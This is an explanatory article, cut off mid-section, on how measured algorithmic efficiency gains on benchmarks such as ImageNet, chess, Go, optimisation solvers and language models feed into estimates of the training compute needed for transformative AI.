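# From efficiency gains on benchmarks to the training compute needed for transformative AI

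## The inference and the quantities it uses

Compute-based forecasting is a way to estimate when a future AI system will become possible. The forecaster estimates how much computation developers would need to train the system and how much they will be able to buy in each coming year, then finds the first year in which they can buy enough. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

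A forecast of the compute needed to train transformative AI requires an estimate of how fast that amount falls as researchers find better algorithms and data. For tasks that computers can already do, researchers can measure this by training an old system and a new one to the same score and comparing the number of operations each took. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and found that the number of operations needed halved about every 16 months. Nobody can do the same for transformative AI, because nobody has trained a transformative system. Cotra took the ImageNet figure as her main guide and used her judgment to choose a slower rate. She acknowledged that the estimate was rough, and wrote in a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that she had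 spent less time on this input than on any of the model's other three main components.

### The quantities

Transformative AI is defined by its effect, not by its design or test scores. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra described that effect as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. A loose collection of specialised programs that automated most research might qualify, but a chatbot that passed every exam and left growth unchanged would not. Since nobody can count the operations behind an effect, Cotra used a proxy called the *transformative model*, a single trained model that would bring about the change if people ran many copies of it.

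Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running the model forward takes two of the six, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, takes the other four. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶.

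A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute, size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, if developers choose the model's size well and have enough data. On that formula, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in compute. For example, a new method that lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent with the same compute improves it as much as doubling the compute would.

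That equivalence is the basis of the *efficiency gain*, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls when algorithms or data improve. If an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and a gain is defined only relative to it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), defined so that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C operations. If f(C) is constant, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and a single number describes it for only one size of training run.

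A gain between two models also doesn't establish a rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month later. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Anson Ho's 2026 overview of software progress for Epoch AI lists this figure among the absurd results that sparse data can produce. Most of the fivefold gain must reflect differences between the two companies rather than discoveries made in that month.

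To state a rate, forecasters usually give a *halving time*, the time in which the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by half. An eightfold gain over 24 months is three halvings, so the halving time is eight months. A halving time of h months corresponds to an annual factor of

2^(12/h).

A halving time of 16 months is equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of 1.68 times. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of 8 months for language models, which is equivalent to 2.83 times a year. An annual factor of g gives a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which is 7.6 months for a factor of 3 and 3.6 months for a factor of 10.

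*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a stated base year or base algorithm, so it grows when a developer uses more operations or uses them more efficiently. Hernandez and Brown introduced the calculation for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute in those experiments had grown 300,000-fold and measured efficiency had grown 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

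The 7.5 million figure is a counterfactual estimate of how much computation people would have needed to reach 2018's results by scaling up 2012's models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Nobody ran that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

### From a rate to a date

The requirement curve shows how much training compute a transformative system would need with the methods of each year. If the requirement halves every H years, the curve is

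R(t) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t − 2020)/H).

R(2020) is the training compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods. The curve falls by about 3/H orders of magnitude per decade. The table applies the formula with R(2020) = 10³⁴ FLOP, a round number from the middle of Cotra's range.

| Halving time | Annual factor | Fall over ten years | Requirement in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.83 | 33,000-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
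| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,000-fold | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 180-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32-fold | 1 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 36 months | 1.26 | 10-fold | 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Cotra based her estimates of R(2020) on biology, which gave the model its name. She assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She inferred the model's number of parameters from that figure, and the number of training examples from the number of parameters. The length of each example came from the *effective horizon*, which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Multiplying these quantities gave medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. Three further anchors used the computation in a human childhood and early adulthood (about 10²⁸ FLOP), the computation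 in all nervous systems over evolution (10⁴¹), and a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (10³³). According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra put 65 per cent of her weight on the brain-sized networks, 25 per cent on the other three anchors, and 10 per cent on the possibility that all of them were far too low.

The rest of the model estimates when developers can afford the required computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to one per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra also assumed that the requirement halves roughly every two to three years, with a limit on the total improvement. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the computation developers can buy meets the requirement. Because R(2020) is a probability distribution,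 the model gives a probability for each year, and Cotra's median was about 2050.

Dividing the requirement by the efficiency gain gives the same crossing date as holding the requirement at R(2020) and multiplying the developers' budget by the gain. The multiplied budget is called *effective* compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, published by Open Philanthropy, uses this second form, in which one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Any doubt about the halving time affects both forms equally.

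The halving time matters even though R(2020) is very uncertain. Cotra told Filan that her distribution for R(2020) spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She also reported that giving all the anchors equal weight, or dropping all but the three brain-sized networks, left the median much as it was, since high and low anchors offset each other. A change in the halving time moves every anchor in the same direction, and its effect grows with time. An estimate of R(2020) that is ten times too high stays ten times too high, whereas the compute requirements implied by 16-month and 24-month halving times differ about sixfold after ten years and 32-fold after twenty.

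The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change the forecast by many years. Suppose effective compute has to rise by twelve orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, including a factor of about 1.3 from better algorithms. At that rate, the rise would take 22 years. If the algorithmic factor alone were raised to 3, which Astral Codex Ten considers closer to what happened, it would take 13 years.

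The rate matters to regulators as well as to forecasters. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if a rule applies only to training runs above a compute threshold, regulators must lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Otherwise developers could train dangerous models beneath it, eventually on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### The four premises

Written out, the inference from a benchmark to transformative AI runs as follows:

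1. Researchers have correctly measured how fast the training compute for a fixed level of performance falls on some task X.
2. The same rate holds at the scale of a transformative training run.
3. The rate carries over from X to the work that a transformative system would have to do.
4. A transformative system is a definite enough target to have had a training requirement in 2020, and that requirement falls as methods improve.
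5. Therefore, the training compute needed for transformative AI falls at the rate measured on X.

Few forecasters accept the conclusion without adjusting it. Cotra, for example, used a slower rate. But an adjustment is a judgment about how far one of the premises fails, so it still makes sense to examine the premises.

Estimates of efficiency gains vary more than a single quoted halving time suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gains of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's overview gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That interval corresponds to halving times from twelve months down to about two. Over a decade, its lower end cuts a compute requirement a thousandfold and its upper end by a factor of 10¹⁷, a spread wider than the gap between most of Cotra's anchors. Some of the disagreement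 is over whether to count post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Epoch AI's best guess includes it, while Ho and colleagues left it out.

An efficiency trend measured on past training runs may also not hold for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues report evidence that most of the gains they could trace in language models came from a few innovations that help more at larger compute budgets. Because budgets grew throughout the period, the measured trend may reflect bigger runs as much as new ideas. Nobody has observed a run at 10³¹ FLOP or above, where the brain-sized anchors begin.

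Cotra's adjustment applies to the premise about carry-over. Researchers could work directly on the ImageNet score, but no one can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, so that compute can fall only as a by-product of progress on other things. The *transfer multiplier* is the size of this correction, defined as the rate of efficiency gain assumed for transformative AI divided by the rate measured on the benchmark. For example, a measured halving time of 16 months and an assumed one of 32 months give a multiplier of one half. Hernandez and Brown did not propose a value, and described how far their trend generalises as an open question.

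If any of those three premises fails, the curve has the wrong slope. If transformative AI is too vague a target, or no amount of compute would have been enough to train it in 2020, the curve has no starting point. Filan pointed out to Cotra that defining transformative AI by its impact leaves open what the program looks like or does. Davidson defines R(2020) more exactly, as the amount of compute with which the experts of 2020 could have trained the system, given two to five years to experiment with that compute and design a training run. This definition describes a possible experiment, but it still assumes that some finite amount would have been enough. If the requirement was infinite, repeated halving would never make it finite. Cotra treated that case separately, as the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossible training run feasible, and the formula for R(t) covers only the steady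 improvement.

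## Measuring gains at a fixed level of performance

The inference begins with a measured gain on some task. Researchers usually report progress as a new record score, which reflects both better algorithms and more compute. Hernandez and Brown kept the score fixed to separate the two. Gains in score are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94, although both are rises of five points. If the score stays fixed, progress on every task can be measured in the same unit, operations saved.

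### Image recognition

The fixed score was AlexNet's, the neural network that set off a wave of interest in the field in 2012. A copy trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time, a measure called top-5 accuracy. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0 per cent, perhaps because it used a different testing method.

Hernandez and Brown then took fifteen later networks, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and noted when each first matched AlexNet. The compute each one needed is

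epochs × images per epoch × FLOP per image,

where an epoch is one pass through the training images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, according to figures its authors supplied. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out, so the gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or 44.

The same arithmetic splits the gain into two factors. A network can need fewer epochs, because it learns more from each pass, or fewer operations per epoch. The table gives both factors, relative to AlexNet, for each network that held the efficiency record at some point.

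| Network | Total gain | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

GoogLeNet learned much faster than AlexNet but used more than twice as much compute per epoch, while the ShuffleNets' gains came slightly more from using less compute per epoch than from learning faster. Some later networks were no improvement by this measure. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up far more accurate than AlexNet but used 38 per cent more compute to reach AlexNet's score. The trend follows only the network that needed the least compute to reach this score at each date, so it describes best practice rather than typical practice in the field.

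A 44-fold gain means that the compute needed halved about 5.5 times, or roughly once every 15 months over the seven years from 2012 to 2019. Hernandez and Brown give the figure as 16 months. A table in their paper puts the period at six years, which would make it 13 months. They estimate that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI, where both worked, invited comparison with other technologies, such as DNA sequencing, with a doubling time of ten months, and solar energy, with a doubling time of six years.

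### How far the 44 depends on details

AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 epochs of training, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 of a percentage point. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold efficiency gain instead of a 44-fold one. The halving time would have changed less, from about 15 months to 17, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. Hernandez and Brown saw no simple way to remove this problem and reported it as a limitation.

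The learning-rate schedule made a larger difference. The learning rate controls how far each update moves a network's parameters, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. The schedule in the public code cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks then reached AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31, so the timing of the cut determined the result regardless of the network's quality. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. An error of that size would lower the headline gain to a factor of 11 to 22 over seven years, which gives a halving time of 19 to 24 months.

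Other choices probably made the estimate too low. Only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for AlexNet's score, since the designers of later networks were aiming at higher ones. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a larger network from 2015, to a size better suited to AlexNet's score, it reached that score 2.1 times as efficiently. As far as they knew, their copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameters than the original, and they left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic. The method also excludes whatever AlexNet itself saved over earlier approaches, because it counts gains only after some system has reached the score. There is no agreed size for these corrections, so they can't be added up to show whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

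### Other tasks

A halving time could also depend on the score chosen. To check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at 92.9 per cent, the level of ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that it was so close to the figure for AlexNet's level. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the ImageNet rate isn't specific to one threshold, though it comes from a single pair of networks and an investigation they called shallow.

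Measuring in dollars gives a very different gain at that same level. Entrants in DawnBench, a competition for fast and cheap training, cut the cost of reaching it from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The dollar cost also depends on chip speed, cloud rental prices and how well the hardware is used, none of which changes the number of operations an algorithm needs.

Hernandez and Brown gathered what they could for other tasks as well.

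| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9 per cent | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

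Hernandez and Brown combined estimates from other papers for their translation and game results, without retraining any models. For example, the translation model Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A small version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its full run, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20 per cent of the way through. It therefore needed about 61 times less compute to reach the same performance (4.0 × 10¹⁹ divided by a fifth of 3.3 × 10¹⁸). For Go, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the full run of DeepMind's program AlphaZero took 4.4 times less compute than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, which raises the gain to about 8.

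The Dota result shows that a halving time can be a poor measure of algorithmic progress. During the ten months OpenAI spent training OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, it repeatedly changed the system's design, and the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks. OpenAI then trained a new copy from scratch on the final version and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Some of the saving came from not having to follow a changing game, but Hernandez and Brown couldn't tell how much. The resulting halving time of 25 days would imply an implausible gain of about 25,000 times in a year. They noted that the Go and Dota gains were each mostly the work of one research group over a short time, and so placed them in a different regime from image recognition and translation.

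They still thought the ImageNet rate was more likely too low than too high for the largest AI systems of the time. Further gains of only 3 times in Go and 5 times in Dota over five years would have put both games ahead of image recognition. But every task in the table had attracted heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on each had been large. A rate measured on such tasks is weak evidence about tasks that researchers neglected or made no progress on.

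### Ratings in chess and Go

Game programs have a much longer record, but it consists of ratings and not of compute at a fixed score. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should take about 64 per cent of the points in a match. Programs gained rating partly because their authors improved them and partly because they ran on faster computers. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated the two by subtraction:

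software gain = total rating gain − (points per hardware doubling × number of doublings).

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. If computer speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 points, hardware accounts for 25 points a year and software for the other 25.

The weakest input was the number of rating points gained from each doubling of computer speed. One older source estimated that a computer six times as fast can search one level deeper in the tree of moves, and experiments in the 1970s had found that each level added about 200 points for programs rated below 2,000. Together, these imply 77 points per doubling. An informal figure repeated on forums was 60. From the Swedish Chess Computer Association's move to new machines in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, after allowing for the extra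 cores and a new operating system. With a doubling every two years, these figures imply that hardware contributed between 0 and almost 40 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace described the estimates as very noisy, but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is one step of the handicap given to a weaker player). Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at the top, and Grace again estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the improvement. Across all the areas she studied, which included physics simulations and some optimisation problems, she found that software had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware.

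Grace advised readers to treat many of these estimates as "optimistic rather than representative", because people write about the problems that are improving and developers improve what they can measure. Her data on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, support this. In competitions that published full results, solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. In a collection of historical solving times that a researcher compiled afterwards, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Faster computers may explain a little of that drop, but the choice of example must explain much more.

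*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) returned to chess and Go a decade later, along with weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributes between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these five fields to computing power, so Grace's estimate of half for hardware is near the bottom of that range. Steady improvement in results also requires exponentially more computation.

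Old and new chess engines are both still available, so researchers can skip the subtraction and match them directly. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), a LessWrong post, played the 2013 version of the engine Stockfish against the 2021 version. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. The computation needed therefore halved about five times in eight years, or once every 19 months, which happens to be close to the ImageNet figure. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

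The same comparison becomes uncertain again when converted back into ratings. The two versions are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of the engine against each other, but 379 apart on a public rating list that includes many different engines. Typical hardware became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021, and giving the old version that much more computation raised its rating by 189 points. So hardware explains either 30 or 50 per cent of the progress, depending on which gap is right.

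hippke also tried Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s. At equal time per move it lost all but 18 of 1,911 games and drew those. It needed roughly 800 times as many positions per move as the 2021 Stockfish to play level, which works out at a halving about every 31 months over 25 years. Here hippke credited software with 77 per cent of the rating gap, compared with about half over the most recent decade, and concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer.

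Doubling the computation adds fewer Elo points as programs get stronger. In an earlier post in the series, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeatedly halved the computation available to Stockfish 8. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, cost 14 Elo points. A halving cost 67 points at around half a million positions and 335 at the bottom of the range, below ten thousand. If a program gains 50 points a year while hardware doubles every two years, the subtraction method attributes 86 per cent of the gain to software at 14 points per doubling, but only 33 per cent at 67 points, even though the programmers could have done the same work in both cases.

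Matching engines by computation removes that problem, but the comparison can be made in two directions. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for experiments that would run a new engine on an old computer and an old engine on a new one. The two results can differ greatly. A new engine might beat an old one with a hundredth of the old computer's power, while the old engine might need ten thousand times the new computer's power to match the new one, because its programmers never designed it to use so much. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet figure corresponds to running the new engine on the old computer, since it measures how much less computation later networks need to match AlexNet's performance.

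These chess figures all measure the computation an engine uses to choose a move. Research on Go provides a measurement of training compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero had. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 1.4 GPU-years of training (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years), spread over about 27 GPUs. ELF OpenGo had taken 74 GPU-years, about 50 times as much. KataGo also used about a tenth as much compute as Leela Zero, an online project that ran for several years. Wu estimated compute by counting how often each program ran its neural network and weighting the count by the network's size, and called the measure crude.

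To find the source of the saving, Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time in runs of about two days. The resulting factors multiply to only 9.1. Four techniques that might work in other games or learning problems account for a factor of 3.6, and two that rely on the rules of Go, such as predicting who will own each point on the board, account for a factor of 2.6. Wu suspected that 9.1 was too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Some of the remaining saving probably comes from differences in engineering between the two projects. Even the general techniques may save less compute elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that chess may need a different division of compute between finishing more games and searching more positions.

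Turning the factor of 50 into a halving time would also be a mistake. The papers on KataGo and ELF OpenGo came out in the same year, and ELF's developers were trying to reproduce AlphaZero, not to do it with less compute. The comparison shows how much waste remained in a recently state-of-the-art method, but not how fast the field removes such waste.

### Optimisation software

Mixed-integer programming offers a test on real commercial problems. The user wants the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, and some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. Companies sell programs called solvers for this, and researchers can run old and new releases on the same computer.

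Hernandez and Brown plotted one such series, on 1,892 problems from universities and industry. Solvers became about 500,000 times faster in 20 years, so solving time halved every 13 months. They warned that Robert Bixby, who designed the benchmark and did the analysis, was chief executive of the solver company Gurobi and had an incentive to show fast progress. They also cautioned that they knew of no related field with more measured progress over the period. Finally, they noted that the tests stopped after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time for any unsolved problem, which understated the older solvers' times and therefore the overall speed-up.

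Linear programming, the simpler case in which no quantity has to be a whole number, improved at a similar rate in data from the same source. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reported that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made one solver 3,300 times faster, while better machines contributed a factor of 1,600. The better algorithms halved solving time about every 16 months. Bixby ran three algorithms on each problem and kept the fastest time, and conceded that the legitimacy of this was debatable.

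*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), a later study by a team with ties to another solver company, found much slower progress. The team ran solvers from around 2001 on a modern computer and compared the best old result on each problem with the best new one. Mixed-integer solvers had become about 50 times faster in twenty years, or 22 per cent a year, so solving time halved every three and a half years. Linear programming solvers had become nine times faster, with solving time halving about every six years. Hardware had improved about twentyfold, so it contributed more than algorithms to progress in linear programming.

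The factor of 50 counts only problems that both generations of solver could finish within a day, 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems in the study, so it leaves out the biggest improvements. In a standard set of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, and the new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. Including them requires choosing a time to record for each failure. With a limit of one hour, and failures counted as one hour, Koch and colleagues found an average speed-up of 37 on the set. Raising the limit to a day makes it 335, and also counting each failure as a hundred times the limit makes it 8,125. Spread over twenty years, these figures give halving times of 46, 29 and 18 months for the same solvers and problems. Koch and colleagues preferred to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

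The difference between 13 months and three and a half years could mean that progress slowed after 2001, since much of Bixby's data is older. The averaging method also matters. Koch and colleagues cite Lodi's comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a solver also included in Bixby's series, which found an average speed-up of 68-fold on 1,734 problems. A halving every 13 months over those sixteen years would give about 28,000-fold. Both analyses cover the same versions and use a similar number of problems, so most of that gap probably comes from how each analyst combined the results.

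Harder problems also show larger gains. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times faster on average, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Grace noticed the same tendency in satisfiability solvers. Analysts commonly drop easy problems because solving times of a fraction of a second are difficult to measure, and this raises the rate of progress they find.

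The ImageNet study avoided the problem of failures only because its threshold was so low that every later network Hernandez and Brown tested could reach it. The threshold was 79.1 per cent, which is about where AlexNet's accuracy levelled off. A comparison at EfficientNet's final accuracy would be impossible, because no amount of further training would have taken a network of AlexNet's size that far. Choosing an old, easy score gives a clear measurement, but only of the reduction in compute needed to reach that score.

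### A checklist

Before using a fixed-threshold measurement in a forecast, a reader can check the following:

1. Which resource did the researchers count? Only training FLOP can go straight into a requirement curve. Running time, search per move and dollars need converting first, and there may be no good way to do it.
2. How steep was the old system's learning curve near the threshold? If it was almost flat, recalculate the gain for a score a fraction of a point lower.
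3. Did both systems get similar tuning for this particular score?
4. Does a second, higher threshold give about the same halving time?
5. If the old system fails on some problems, what did the researchers write down for them?
6. How many years and how many independent groups does the series cover? With one pair of systems, quote the gain and leave out the rate.
7. Who chose the task, and had it already become known for fast progress?

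## Estimating one rate from many models

A fixed-threshold measurement uses only the few models that set a record for reaching one score. Starting in 2022, some researchers instead fitted statistical models to the score, date and training compute of every system they could find.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed why relying on a single accuracy threshold can be misleading. They estimated the halving time on ImageNet at five levels of top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is how often a network's first guess is right, and AlexNet's was about 63 per cent.

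| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.7 months |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 months |
| 84 per cent | 5.4 months |
| 88 per cent | 20 days |

Progress looks faster at harder thresholds because early networks, like the old solvers, need far more compute there or fail altogether. But most of the tenfold spread comes from the last row. For thresholds up to 84 per cent, the halving time changes by less than a third. The problem is worst for thresholds near the current record, which at the time was about 87 per cent without extra training data.

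### A fit to image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative was to fit one formula to 124 published networks. It gives each network an effective compute budget, in logarithms:

α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute).

An effective data budget has the same form, and a shortage of either budget limits accuracy. The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to the budget, while a year of better algorithms adds 0.159. Algorithms thus supply the equivalent of a doubling in 0.107/0.159 of a year, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and reported an average of 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

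Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons for finding faster progress than Hernandez and Brown, who had used a low threshold and had rerun old networks with modern software libraries, which may have hidden some of the improvement. The second reason is doubtful, because a better library makes a chip run operations faster without reducing their number. It could shorten the estimated halving time only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred a network's compute from its training time.

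Their dataset was also too small to show whether progress sped up or slowed down, so they assumed a constant rate.

### The augmented scaling law

For language models, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β determine how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows.

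The law describes one fixed way of training. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time:

L = E + A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β.

Here t is the number of years since some base year. If g_D is 0.69, the effective data from a given number of tokens doubles every year. A regression estimates how much each year lowers the data term (β × g_D, which Ho and colleagues call β_year) and how much extra data lowers it (β). Dividing β_year by β gives g_D, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g_D. The calculation for parameters is the same.

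Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up:

halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. In 24 months their product doubles three times, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models' scores came from WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, three collections of English text that researchers had used for years to test how well a model predicts the next word. Most of the data came from about 200 papers, and Ho and colleagues evaluated 25 models themselves. In the main analysis they kept at most three models from any paper, which excluded about 50 more.

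They then compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. Their preferred version, which drops the floor E, explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out scores. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. There was not enough data to tell which version was right, and some versions in which the exponents change over time did almost as well.

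At this rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues found no reduction as large as 10,000-fold in their data. This is not surprising because, as they point out, nobody in 2014 trained a huge model that a later small one could match, but it makes the long-run figure an extrapolation. The fit is also less reliable with less data. On the 127 models that did not use the Transformer design, the central estimate was 8.8 months but was no longer statistically significant.

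The preprint and the published paper both estimate a halving time of eight months, but they give different intervals. The preprint's abstract has a 95 per cent interval of around 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS has a 90 per cent interval of around 2 to 22 months, although a 90 per cent interval would normally be the narrower one. In Epoch AI's 2026 overview, Anson Ho explains that the wider interval comes from updated data. Ho expresses it as efficiency gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which is equivalent to 2 to 22 months, but labels it a 95 per cent interval.

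The difference between the preprint's interval and the published one matters more in annual factors than in months. The preprint's unrounded interval corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and the published interval's upper end is ten times as high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, which appears to be the preprint's interval.

### When better labs choose different amounts of compute

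Both fits estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, as whatever improvement compute and data leave unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate total factor productivity, as the economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. If the estimated effect of compute is wrong, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be wrong too.

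*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency depends only on the date, so all labs are equally efficient at any given time. But labs differ in efficiency, and they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

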